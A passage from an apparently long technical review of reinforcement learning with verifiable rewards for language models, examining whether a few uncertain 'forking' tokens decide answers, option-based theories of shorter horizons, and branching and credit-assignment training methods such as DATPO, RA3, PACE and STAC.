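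Every rule except random replacement reached the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 after replacing between 5 and 30 per cent of tokens. The last rule needed the fewest replacements, around 10 per cent, and entropy needed the most. The last rule leaves a token alone when the trained model also assigns it a high probability, whereas the other rules replace tokens regardless of what the base model sampled. Needing fewer replacements therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the last rule finds more important positions.

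Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, which changed 1 to 8 per cent of tokens. With these changes, the base model matched the trained model's accuracy in one of four model pairs, came close in another, and improved substantially in the other two.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction directly by using the base model's entropy to find the tenth of positions where the two models' predictions differed most. A randomly chosen position from that tenth had higher entropy than one from the rest about 95 per cent of the time. A classifier using several measures of the base model's confidence did slightly better. To catch 90 per cent of the positions in that tenth, it would have to flag about 15 to 17 per cent of all positions.

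Some of this success is expected, since almost any change in a model's scores shows up most where the model is uncertain. The success also doesn't show which of the flagged positions affect the answer. But it does provide a rough guide, before training begins, to where to look.

Choosing the right token is harder. Zhang and colleagues tried the base model's own first choice, as well as fixed rules based on patterns in the trained model's output. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, so one rule made the base model write "Wait" when it was about to start a new section after a formula. Accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. There is also no short list of substitutions to learn, because the mixed answers contained 83,710 different pairs of original and replacement tokens, and the 100 most common pairs made up only 17 per cent of all replacements.

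The number of swaps counts only the choices on which training changed the model's preference, not all the choices in a text. If the base model was evenly split between a good method and a bad one, and training didn't change that, the divergence at that position would be zero and neither experiment would swap the token, even though the choice would still decide whether the answer was right.

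## From few choices to a shorter horizon: the argument examined

A trained model's advantage over its base model can depend on fewer than 300 tokens in an answer of several thousand. If this means the answer contains only about that many decisions, the problem is much shorter than its token count suggests. This argument requires a way to treat a stretch of tokens as one action, which reinforcement learning has had since the 1990s.

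### Actions that last

People seldom choose one muscle movement at a time. Someone who wants to leave a room decides to open the door, and the reaching, gripping and turning follow. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, use this example to introduce options, which are courses of action that last for a variable number of steps. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the option can start (here, anywhere with a door);
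- a policy, which picks the small actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state (here, 1 once the door is open).

The policy can respond to events, so it can tighten the grip if the handle slips. A fixed sequence of movements, known as a macro-action, can't do this.

An agent that chooses only among options, and carries each one through to its end, makes decisions at irregular intervals. Its problem is then a semi-Markov decision process, meaning a decision process whose actions can take different lengths of time. The value of starting option $o$ in state $s$ is

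$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_k+\gamma^{k}V(s_k)\big],$$

where $k$ is the number of steps the option lasts, $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the rewards along the way, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A language model under RLVR usually has no discount and gets one reward at the end. The value of an option that stops partway through an answer is then just the average success probability at the point where it stops.

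Sutton and colleagues show what this can save with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent moves one cell at a time, and a third of its moves go in the wrong direction. Each room has two options, one for walking to each exit. The planner works outwards from the goal's value. With single moves, accurate values spread one cell per round. With the hallway options and a goal in a hallway, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

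When the goal was moved to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could no longer solve the task, because they lead only to hallways. Adding the single moves back made the task solvable, and planning was still much faster than with single moves alone. Extra options can slow planning down, so the speedup depends on options that suit the task.

### The argument and who makes it

Applied to text, the case for a shorter horizon has four steps:

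1. A pretrained model is nearly certain of most of the tokens it writes.
2. Among the remaining tokens, only a few decide whether the answer is right.
3. The text between one deciding token and the next works like an option, which the model carries out once it has started.
4. The difficulty of learning depends on the number of choices, not on the number of tokens.

If all four hold, pretraining has turned a problem of 10,000 steps into one of perhaps a few dozen, which would help explain why one reward per answer is enough.

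Several papers make part of this argument. Wang and colleagues argue for the first two steps, but they propose that the benefit is better exploration, not a shorter horizon. Akgül and colleagues call every position above an entropy threshold a decision point, and their title describes reinforcement learning as "sparse policy selection". *Sparse but Critical* similarly concludes that training steers the model at a small number of positions. The last two papers are about what training changes, not how many choices an answer contains.

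The claim about the horizon appears explicitly in work by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*. They define action abstractions on the model of options and analyse policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. It finds the best available policy after at most

$$N=O\!\left(\frac{|S|\,(|Z|-1)}{1-\bar\gamma}\right),\qquad \bar\gamma=\sup_{s,z}\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\mid s,z\big]$$

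rounds, where $|S|$ is the number of states, $|Z|$ is the number of abstract actions and $\tau$ is the number of tokens an action lasts. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\bar\gamma)$ is 100 for one-token actions, about 20 if every action lasts five tokens, and about 5.5 if every action lasts twenty. They conclude that longer actions shorten the effective planning horizon.

This is an upper limit for a method that keeps a separate value for every state. In RLVR, each unfinished text is a state, and the number of possible texts is astronomical, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Their abstractions are also hidden variables that a model learns to infer from example programs, rather than stretches of text between high-entropy tokens treated as single actions.

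### Three counts that differ by a factor of thousands

The first step of the argument is well supported, since about half the tokens Wang and colleagues measured had almost no entropy. But the claim that most tokens are nearly forced doesn't specify how many are not, and the available counts differ enormously.

| Kind of token | Number per answer | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| High-entropy tokens (top fifth) | About 2,400 | Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, answers of about 12,200 tokens |
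| Swaps that recover or remove the gain from training | 13 to 280 | Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 and 2025, answers of roughly 600 to 3,600 tokens |
| Detected cliffs | 0.44 | Seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, on school and competition problems |

The counts disagree partly because the answers differ in length and difficulty, but mainly because each count measures something different. High-entropy tokens are by definition a fixed share of the text. Swaps are the places where training changed the model's preference. Cliffs are single-token drops big enough to detect with 64 rollouts. The average number of cliffs also describes a typical answer poorly, because Ko and colleagues found none in most answers and more than one in nearly half of the rest.

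Two findings suggest that 2,400 is far too high a count of decisions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* reports that most planning tokens are among the 30 per cent with the highest entropy, but that fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens serve planning. In a 12,200-token answer, fewer than 366 high-entropy tokens would serve planning, and there would be even fewer plans, since a planning phrase has several tokens. Because many of the other high-entropy tokens are choices of wording, *Reasoning Pattern Matters* looks for forks by substituting tokens and running rollouts.

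High-entropy tokens also occur in clusters. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) branched answers at their most uncertain points and found that the four highest-entropy tokens were often close together. Requiring them to be at least 10 per cent of the answer's length apart raised the pass rate from 12.0 to 15.3. Choosing branch points by the entropy of whole sentences worked better still. Several uncertain tokens in a row may therefore be parts of one decision, such as how to phrase the next step.

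The nearly forced tokens raise the opposite worry, because over thousands of them the model will still sometimes pick an unlikely alternative. A token with an entropy of 0.01 nats has up to about 0.13 per cent probability on its alternatives. If half of a 12,200-token answer sits at that limit, the model will pick an alternative about eight times in that half. Most of these picks will do no harm, and a sampler that discards unlikely tokens can prevent them. The first step of the argument still holds if it is limited to the claim that most tokens are nearly forced, but it doesn't show that the remaining choices are few.

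### Large jumps are rare in any task

Simple arithmetic makes large jumps in success probability rare in any task with a single reward. Researchers who measure success probability do find few large jumps, but this may be weaker evidence for the second step than it seems.

Let $V_t$ be the success probability after $t$ tokens. It starts at $V_0$ and ends at the reward, which is 1 or 0. Whatever the model has written so far, the next change in $V$ averages zero, since the weighted advantages at each position cancel. A later change is therefore uncorrelated with all earlier ones. When we square the total change and take the average, the products of different changes disappear and only the squares remain:

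$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t-V_{t-1})^2\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(V_T-V_0)^2\big]=V_0(1-V_0)\le 0.25.$$

If the reward can also take values between 0 and 1, the total can only be smaller. In a noisy environment, such as a website that sometimes fails to respond, the same limit also covers unpredictable events in the environment. Li separates the environment's contribution from the model's, and anything the environment contributes leaves less of the limit for the model's choices.

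A change of 0.2 or more accounts for at least 0.2² = 0.04 of the 0.25, so attempts can average at most 0.25/0.04 = 6.25 such changes. Individual attempts can have more. The limit on the average holds however long the task is, and it applies equally to a language model that writes 10,000 tokens and a robot that sends 10,000 motor commands.

Two coin-tossing games show that the number of large jumps in the chance of winning is a poor guide to a game's effective length. In the first, a player starts with two coins, bets one on each fair toss, and stops at zero or five. Every toss changes the chance of winning by 0.2, and the game lasts six tosses on average. In the second, the player starts with 100 coins and stops at zero or 200. Every toss changes the chance of winning by 0.005, and the game lasts 10,000 tosses on average. The second game has no large jumps, but none of its tosses can be ignored,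 because they all matter equally.

Evidence that a few tokens decide an answer would have to show that they account for a large share of the total squared change. Six tosses account for all of it in the short game, while any six account for about 0.06 per cent in the long game. Text could resemble either game, or fall anywhere in between, without exceeding the limit of 6.25.

This share is hard to measure by estimating $V$ after every token and adding up the squared differences, because sampling noise can dominate the sum. With 64 rollouts per estimate, the difference between two estimates has a sampling variance of up to 2 × 0.25/64, or about 0.0078. Over 1,000 positions, noise alone can add 7.8 to the sum, about 31 times the largest possible true total. The noise also makes the change in $V$ look evenly spread, because it affects every position.

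Subtracting the expected noise, as Li recommends for estimates of policy variance, removes the bias but leaves a random error. If the noise is roughly normal, that error is about 0.43 for one answer, which is still larger than the 0.25 being measured. Averaging over 100 answers would reduce it to about 0.04.

A method that takes less compute avoids most of the problem. The total squared change is $V_0(1-V_0)$, so a researcher can calculate it from the success rate alone. Only the largest changes then need accurate measurements, with fresh rollouts to remove the selection effect.

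We can make a rough first estimate from Ko and colleagues' counts. Of their 709 cliffs, 80 had a measured drop of at least 0.50 and another 40 had a drop of at least 0.40. Noise almost never produces drops that large. The squares of these 120 drops add up to at least 26.7, or 0.017 per answer, which is about 7 per cent of the maximum of 0.25. The true total must have been lower than 0.25, because many problems were very easy or nearly impossible for the model. If it averaged 0.10, the share would be 17 per cent. The measured drops may be somewhat larger than the true ones, but the estimate also leaves out all smaller drops and sudden rises.

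By this estimate, fewer than one token per ten answers accounts for a noticeable part of the total squared change. The change is much more concentrated than in the long coin game, which supports the claim that single tokens sometimes decide an answer. The estimate doesn't show where the rest of the squared change lies.

The smooth curves that Bigelow, Zur and colleagues obtained with 1,000 continuations per token also point towards a few sharp changes. But even with that many samples, the difference between neighbouring positions has a standard error of up to 0.022, so individual steps of 0.005 would be too small to detect. Many such steps would make the curve wander between forks, whereas it would stay level if only a few tokens were decisive. In longer AIME answers, Bachmann and colleagues often saw success probability rise gradually or unevenly, which looks more like wandering.

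### Whether stretches of text are options

The third step is easy to satisfy formally. For any token, we can define an option that writes this token and then lets the model continue until its entropy next rises above a threshold. This option can start wherever the previous one stopped, its policy is the language model, and it has a clear end, so the result that turns options into a semi-Markov decision process applies. But that result applies to any options, including "write seven tokens and stop", so meeting the definition doesn't show that the stretches are useful units.

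One problem is that the stretches between high-entropy tokens are short. If a fifth of all tokens are above the threshold, the average stretch is only five tokens long, so a long answer still has thousands of decisions. Clusters of high-entropy tokens make this worse for the bound by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, because it depends on the shortest-lasting action available in any state. Two high-entropy tokens in a row create an option that lasts one token, which returns the factor in the bound to its value without options.

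Raising the threshold would lengthen the stretches, but it would also hide more choices inside them. The choice between "30" and "35" in the multiplication example already has entropy below the top-fifth threshold, so it would fall inside an option even though it nearly decides the answer.

Options are also supposed to be reusable. The hallway option works from every cell in its room, and the planner can reuse the same knowledge of where it leads. But a stretch of text starts from a prefix that may never occur again. The reply is that the model doesn't store each stretch separately. Its parameters contain general skills, such as long multiplication, that help with thousands of problems. Zhang, Yu and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a small set of transferable skills can replace a very large set of token-level actions.

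That reply is plausible for skills, but skills and low-entropy stretches don't have the same boundaries. Factorising a number is a reusable skill that ends when all the factors have been found. Along the way, the model may be uncertain about which factor to try first or how to lay out the working. An entropy threshold would then split this one skill into many options.

The more serious difficulty arises when a model is confident and wrong within a stretch. Suppose it assigns 99.9 per cent probability to 35 as the answer to 15 × 2. It will make this mistake whichever method it chose earlier, so better choices between stretches can't help, just as an agent with only hallway options can't reach a goal in the middle of a room. As at other exploration forks, reinforcement learning has few correct examples to reward here, and a search for uncertain tokens would miss this position.

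Sutton and colleagues propose interrupting options that turn out badly. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing, $Q(s,o)$, with the value of choosing again, $V(s)$, and switches if choosing again is better. A model that writes "Wait" and checks its work does something similar. But it has no explicit estimate of either value, so it may continue with a mistake or interrupt a correct calculation.

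Planning agents outside language have a related weakness. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate their own intermediate targets and found that most pursue even impossible ones. The agents performed better when they also learned to judge whether a target was feasible. An abstract plan is therefore unreliable if the agent can't tell when part of it won't work.

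RLVR doesn't treat the stretches between forking tokens as fixed. Ordinary training updates every token, and DAPO changed some predictions that the base model had been confident about. RLVR therefore changes the supposed options while the model learns to choose between them. This makes the training more powerful than learning over a fixed set of options, but the number of uncertain tokens then doesn't measure everything the model has to learn.

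### Ten choices among ten thousand tokens

Li analyses a simple case in which the fourth step can be checked exactly. An answer contains a chain of choices, each between a right token and a wrong one, and it succeeds only if every choice is right. With ten choices, each right with probability 0.9, the answer succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

If we insert 1,000 completely forced tokens after each choice, the answer grows from 10 tokens to about 10,000, but the success probability is still 0.35. A forced token has an advantage of zero, and because its probability is already 1, its log-probability gradient is also zero, so it adds neither signal nor noise to the update. DAPO divides the sum over tokens by the number of tokens, so the padding would shrink the update's signal and noise by the same factor.

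Generating the padding still takes time and memory. Real padding is also not quite forced. If each of the 10,000 tokens had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the answer, the success probability would fall from 0.35 to 0.13.

The choices themselves remain expensive. Let $p$ be the probability of making a choice correctly and $P$ the probability of getting all the later ones right. The right token's advantage is $(1-p)P$, but a single rollout after it returns only a 1 or a 0, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$. From Li's formula for the signal-to-noise ratio, the number of rollouts needed for the signal to match the noise is

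$$n=\frac{1-P}{(1-p)^2\,P}.$$

For the first of the ten choices, $P$ is 0.9⁹, or 0.39. The right token's advantage is about 0.039, and measuring it takes 158 rollouts. The last choice needs only one rollout because no later choices add noise. The table shows how the number of rollouts needed for the first choice grows as the chain gets longer.

| Number of choices | Chance of getting each right | Success probability | Rollouts per success after a right first choice | Rollouts to measure that choice's advantage |
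|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 158 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 640 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 175 | About 17,400 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 2.7 | About 17,000 |

In the first three rows, the number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with the number of choices, and forced tokens don't affect it. The last row has almost the same success probability as the first, so about as many rollouts succeed. But measuring one choice's credit takes about a hundred times as many rollouts, partly because each choice makes less difference. Both comparisons support the claim that choices matter more than tokens.

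If the 280 swaps behind DAPO's 45 per cent on AIME 2024 were choices in a chain where any wrong choice ruins the answer, the model would have to get each one right 99.7 per cent of the time. More likely, most wrong choices don't ruin the answer. Some answers recover after a cliff, and many problems can be solved in more than one way. The chain therefore exaggerates the difficulty of real text by an unknown amount.

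A trainer can avoid the exponential growth in compute by estimating the success probability along the way and judging each choice by the estimate at the next one. In the chain, the logarithm of the success probability is a sum, with each choice contributing log 0.9, or about −0.105. The trainer can learn these contributions one at a time. Li points out that the errors in the estimates must be small relative to the values being estimated. At the first of fifty choices, the right token's advantage is only about 0.0006, so an estimator with errors of 0.01 would be useless. Li predicts that estimators trained on logarithms will do best on long tasks. GRPO has no such estimator, so the compute it needs still grows exponentially.

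The chain also shows a weakness in using cliffs to count choices. When the model gets one of the ten choices right, its success probability rises by at most 0.10. When it gets one wrong, the probability falls to zero from between 0.35 and 0.90. Since each failed answer has exactly one large drop and correct answers have none, the average is 0.65 large drops per answer. With a hundred choices at 0.99 each, the average is 0.63. Ko and colleagues' average of 0.44 would be compatible with either, even if their measurements were perfect.

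Concentration within one answer has the same limitation. Wrong tokens account for 90 per cent of the total squared change in the ten-choice chain and 99 per cent in the hundred-choice chain. Each failure comes from one token, but it can be a different token every time. To count the choices, a researcher would need the policy variance at each position, which includes the mistakes the model could have made there but didn't. In the ten-choice chain, each choice accounts for between 6 and 15 per cent of the total policy variance.

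### Choices for whom

All of these quantities depend on the model as well as the problem. A model with random parameters would have high entropy at every token, so every token would count as a choice. A model that always writes its most likely token has zero policy variance everywhere. By that measure, none of its tokens would count as choices, although it would still get many problems wrong.

Ko and colleagues' comparison of two models gives a less extreme example. They took cliffs where Qwen3-0.6B was uncertain but had written its first choice, and gave Qwen3-8B the same preceding text. The larger model preferred a different token at 24 of the 52 positions. With the roles reversed, the smaller model preferred a different token at 10 of 33. Some of these cliffs are probably false alarms, and two models will often disagree where one is uncertain. Even so, a decision that is open for one model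 may already be settled for another, or open in a different way.

Pretraining is therefore a more accurate explanation for the shorter horizon than language is. In the control tasks that Wang and colleagues contrast with text, policies are usually designed to be about equally uncertain at every action. A robot that first learned by imitating skilled movements, and could learn its own level of uncertainty, might also be nearly sure of most of its actions. Attributing the shorter horizon to language would require comparing language models with pretrained robots of that kind, to see whether the robots' policy variance is spread over more of their actions.

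Further training changes the fork count again. If it raised the chance of getting each choice right in the ten-choice chain from 0.9 to 0.99, the success probability would rise from 0.35 to 0.90 and the total squared change would fall from 0.23 to 0.09. A search with a fixed threshold would find fewer forks, although the model could still go wrong in ten places.

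## Training methods built on forks or on longer units of text

If an answer contains only a few real choices, a training method that focuses on those choices should need fewer samples than one that treats every token alike. Several groups have built such methods, and most report gains over GRPO. But these methods often also estimate value more accurately, produce more varied samples or use more compute, and any of these differences could explain the gains even if focusing on fewer decisions didn't help.

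### Branching at uncertain points

GRPO samples every answer from the beginning. A tree method samples a few complete answers, goes back to chosen points in them and samples new continuations from there. Branches from the same point share the text before it, which saves tokens, and their success rate estimates the value at that point. If high-entropy tokens mark the real decision points, they should be good places to branch.

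*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2026. For each problem, the team fixed one answer, chose four points in it and sampled four branches from each. The chance that at least one of the 17 answers was correct was 10.0 per cent with random points, 12.0 with the highest-entropy tokens and 13.3 with evenly spaced points. High-entropy tokens did worse than even spacing, which ignores the text, because of the clustering described earlier. Branching at the start of the sentences with the highest average entropy gave 17.3 per cent. The difference between the lowest and highest results is only about two of the 30 problems, averaged over five repeats.

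The team then trained the base version of the model with each rule and tested it on MATH500.

| Where the branches start | Average accuracy (%) | At least one of 8 attempts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random points | 61.5 | 81.6 |
| Evenly spaced points | 61.1 | 80.6 |
| Steps that later text attends to most | 62.1 | 80.7 |
| Highest-entropy tokens | 61.3 | 80.3 |
| Highest-entropy sentences | 63.5 | 81.7 |

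Branching at high-entropy tokens was no better than branching at random. Branching based on sentence entropy raised average accuracy by two points over random branching but hardly changed the chance of at least one success. These results modestly support the idea that choices lie in sentences rather than in single tokens.

The complete method, DATPO, also gives harder problems more branches and rewards correct branches that differ in meaning from their neighbours. Across five tests, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 22.4 per cent accuracy with DATPO, compared with 20.7 per cent with GRPO. Its chance of at least one success in 8 or 64 attempts, depending on the test, rose from 48.2 per cent with GRPO to 54.9 per cent. When every problem got the same number of branches, that chance was 49.8 per cent. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from sampling hard problems more often, although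 the version with equal branching also used narrower trees.

DATPO and GRPO generated nearly the same number of tokens per question, but DATPO took 60.3 hours on one processor and GRPO took 26.3. Branches can't start until the first answers are finished, and comparing their meanings takes extra time. GRPO could have sampled about twice as many answers in the same time. In a separate experiment, larger GRPO groups improved coverage when the training problems were hard, so giving both methods equal training time might narrow the gap between them.

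For agents that use tools, the end of each tool call is another possible place to branch. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, measured entropy in models that could search the web or run Python. It rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result, and more after searches than after Python output. Their method, ARPO, samples some complete runs and calculates

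$$P_t=\alpha+\beta\,\Delta H_t$$

after each tool call, where $\Delta H_t$ is the change in entropy since the start of the run and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. If $P_t$ exceeds a threshold, the program starts extra branches there. Dong and colleagues call $P_t$ a probability, but the rule involves no chance.

They report better results across 13 benchmarks than methods that sample whole runs, with half as many tool calls. Any branching method would save some calls, because branches share the tool results from before they split. A comparison with the same number of branches started after randomly chosen tool calls would show how much the entropy rule adds.

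High entropy after a tool call also may not mean that the model faces an important choice. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the difference between the tool's text and the model's own reasoning. High-entropy tool calls can cluster too, so *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) penalises branching at consecutive ones to keep them from using too much of the sampling budget.

### Credit for stretches of text

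Trees also change how training assigns credit. DATPO divides each answer into blocks at the branching points and estimates the success probability at each point from the rollouts that continue from it, an approach it takes from an earlier method called VinePPO. Before the bonus for variety, the advantage of a block is

$$\hat A(b)=r(b)+\hat V(\text{end of }b)-\hat V(\text{start of }b),$$

where $r(b)$ is the final reward if the answer ends in that block, and zero otherwise. The estimate $\hat V$ at the end of an answer is also zero. If the estimated success probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75 across a block, every token in the block gets +0.25, even if the answer later fails.

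This is more precise than giving the whole answer one advantage, but that would be true wherever the boundaries fell. The estimates are also rough, because with four rollouts an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of 0.25.

Progressive point matching, a method from Fu and colleagues, assigns credit to segments of text without branching. It lists the intermediate results in a reference solution, such as a lemma or the value of an unknown. A judge counts how many of these the model has reached by the end of each segment, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count.

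A simple reward for intermediate results could favour a model that collects many of them but never finishes. Progressive point matching therefore gives full credit for an intermediate result when the model reaches a later one that makes it unnecessary, so a correct final answer earns the maximum even if the model took a different route. Fu and colleagues prove that, if some policy can always solve the problem, the best policies under this reward are the same as under the final reward alone.

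With only a final reward, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of sub-problems, $n$. If every token receives the answer's total partial credit, the ratio shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. With separate credit for each segment, it shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$ under the paper's assumptions, and it can grow when the sub-problems are independent.

The middle case is a control because it uses the same kind of partial reward without dividing it among segments. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic word problems requiring 8, 16 or 24 chained steps, with 400 million training tokens per method.

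| Steps in the problem | Untrained (%) | Final reward only (%) | Partial credit for the whole answer (%) | Partial credit for each segment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4 | 68.4 | 75.8 | 65.2 |
| 16 | 5.6 | 8.4 | 33.4 | 41.5 |
| 24 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 19.1 |

At 8 steps, dividing partial credit among segments does slightly worse than using the final reward alone. At 16 steps, partial credit for the whole answer adds 25 points over the final reward alone, and dividing it among segments adds another 8. At 24 steps, only segment-level credit helps. This fits the theory that precise credit matters more when the task has more sub-problems.

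The experiment shows that better value information helps on long tasks, whether or not the text between boundaries behaves like a single action. It doesn't show that the model makes fewer decisions, because the segments were four chunks of equal length, with no attempt to place the boundaries at forks. The method also had information that final-reward training lacks, since a Gemini model compared each partial answer with a correct solution.

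The gains were less consistent on competition mathematics. After training on problems with reference solutions written by another Gemini model, progressive point matching scored 37.9 per cent on HMMT 2025, a student competition, and GRPO scored 35.4. On AIME 2025, progressive point matching scored 53.5 per cent and GRPO scored 56.0.

### Larger actions

The methods described so far change where the training program samples or measures, but they still treat each token as an action. *MA-RLHF* (2024) groups several tokens into one macro action when training on human preferences.

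Grouping tokens into macro actions could help even if the number of real choices stayed the same. PPO implementations often pass credit backwards with a decay factor, for example 0.95 per action. After 100 one-token actions, less than 1 per cent of the signal remains (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). If each action lasts five tokens, the same 100 tokens make only 20 actions, and 36 per cent remains (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A test of whether macro actions reduce the number of decisions would therefore need a token-level baseline with a slower decay. Under GRPO, all tokens in an answer already share one advantage, so grouping them would not change their credit.

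Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who derived the bound on planning rounds for longer actions, also built a training method called RA3 around the idea. It treats each line of Python as a small action and a comment as an abstract action that covers the lines below it. The model first practises adding comments to existing programs. Its reward rises when the actual next lines become more probable and falls by 0.05 for each comment. The model then trains on the commented programs by ordinary next-token prediction.

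The comparison models trained on the same programs without the added comments. The table gives average first-attempt scores on four programming tests.

| Model | Before this training | Ordinary training | RA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.3 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 |

RA3 gained 4.5 and 4.9 points over ordinary training on the two small models but only 1.2 on the large one. The RA3 models also learned faster and reached higher scores in later GRPO training.

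Varying the penalty partly tests whether extra text alone produces the gain. With a very small penalty, the model commented on nearly every line, and the team reports no advantage over ordinary training. With the default penalty, it commented on fewer than 40 per cent of lines. With a penalty of 0.2, it stopped commenting, which made RA3 equivalent to ordinary training. Extra text therefore isn't enough by itself, although comments may also be less informative when they appear on every line.

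Comments add tokens, and the later GRPO training still updates the model token by token. A comment may help by stating a plan that makes the next lines easier to write, without reducing the number of choices. Placing the same number of comments at random lines would show whether it matters that each comment covers a coherent stretch of code.

### When to choose again

An agent that acts in several steps also has to decide how long to follow a plan before looking at the results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make this choice. The model generates eight actions, chooses to carry out the first one, two, four or all eight, and then observes the environment again. A task fails if it exceeds the limit on the number of these rounds.

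On each task, the team used one trained model to compare the learned timing with fixed, random and entropy-based timing. The tasks were two visual puzzles and two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). The table shows the best fixed number of actions for each task and the better of two entropy rules, both chosen after seeing the test results.

| Task | Best fixed number (%) | Random (%) | Entropy rule (%) | PACE (%) |
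|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle | 45.3 | 35.9 | 46.9 | 60.9 |
| Sokoban | 32.8 | 15.6 | 29.7 | 35.9 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 45.7 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 38.5 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 48.7 |
| ScienceWorld, short | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 44.9 |
| ScienceWorld, medium | 58.2 | 54.5 | 47.3 | 69.1 |
| ScienceWorld, long | 44.3 | 23.6 | 16.4 | 57.4 |

PACE did best on every task and used fewer rounds than the best fixed number. The timing methods shared a model on each task, so differences in training can't explain the gaps between the columns. But the shared model favours PACE, because it learned its actions together with PACE's timing. On the sliding puzzle, the best fixed number scored 48.4 per cent before reinforcement learning and 45.3 afterwards. On Sokoban, it fell from 34.4 to 32.8, and PACE beat the earlier score by only 1.5 points. The Sokoban scores are all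 multiples of 1/64, so that lead is probably one puzzle. Training another model with a fixed number of actions throughout would be a fairer comparison.

The entropy rules worked poorly for choosing when to observe again. They did worse than random timing on three of the seven tasks and beat the best fixed number on only one. An agent can assign high probability to its next move and still need to check the result, as when it pushes a Sokoban box towards a corner where the box would get stuck.

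The limit on rounds favors longer plans, because an agent that observes after every action may run out of rounds. But the limit alone doesn't explain the result, because PACE still led the best fixed number by 4.7 to 15.0 points when the team relaxed the limit without retraining.

### Subgoals that last too briefly

Another approach has an agent write down a subgoal, such as "heat the object", and keep it for several actions. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, studied an existing system of this kind, HiPER. On every turn, HiPER keeps or replaces its subgoal and then takes an action. They found that on 55 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 60 per cent in WebShop, a simulated online shop, HiPER replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn.

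HiPER still did much better than methods without subgoals. With Qwen3-0.6B on ALFWorld, success rates were 37.5 per cent for GRPO, 59.1 per cent for GiGPO, which adds separate credit for each step, and 83.3 per cent for HiPER. Many of HiPER's subgoals lasted just one turn, so it is hard to attribute its lead mainly to fewer decisions. HiPER also trains a value estimator, while GRPO and GiGPO calculate advantages by comparing samples. In addition, writing a subgoal gives the model some extra text to reason with.

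The team's own method, STAC, gives a more direct test of duration by making subgoals last longer without changing the task reward or the value estimator. It subtracts a penalty from the advantage of replacing a subgoal after one turn, and the same penalty from the advantage of keeping one that has lasted eight turns or more.

| Penalty | Turns that replace a one-turn subgoal (%) | ALFWorld success (%) |
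|---|---|---|
| 0 (HiPER) | 55.3 | 83.3 |
| 0.025 | 31.8 | 87.2 |
| 0.05 | 17.6 | 90.1 |
| 0.10 | 7.3 | 91.4 |
| 0.20 | 4.5 | 90.9 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 87.5 |

With the 0.10 penalty, subgoals lasted four turns on average, and success was 8.1 points higher than with HiPER. On WebShop, the gain was 7.9 points. The rise and fall in the table suggest that longer subgoals help up to a point, which is some of the clearest evidence that duration itself matters. But HiPER had already achieved 46 of the 54 points that STAC gained over GRPO on ALFWorld.

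The results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of about three points. The team chose the penalty using ALFWorld validation scores. One HiPER run finished with only 1.6 per cent of its outputs in the required format, so some of STAC's gain may come from keeping outputs in that format. The team notes that a simple ban on replacing one-turn subgoals might work equally well.

Methods other than HiPER can also be unstable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, describe two common failures in systems that learn options. Either one option takes over completely, or the system switches options at every step. In both cases, the system makes little use of its ability to take larger actions.

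### Abstract actions inside a network

A model might already represent larger actions internally. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for them in networks trained to predict the next action of an agent moving between coloured locations. The agent was either on a grid or a simulated four-legged robot. The training data included the agent's observations and movements but not its destination. In the grid environment, a simple classifier could still identify the current destination from the network's internal activations.

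The researchers then trained a matrix $U$ for each destination, which changes the activations $e$ partway through the network:

$$e\leftarrow e+Ue.$$

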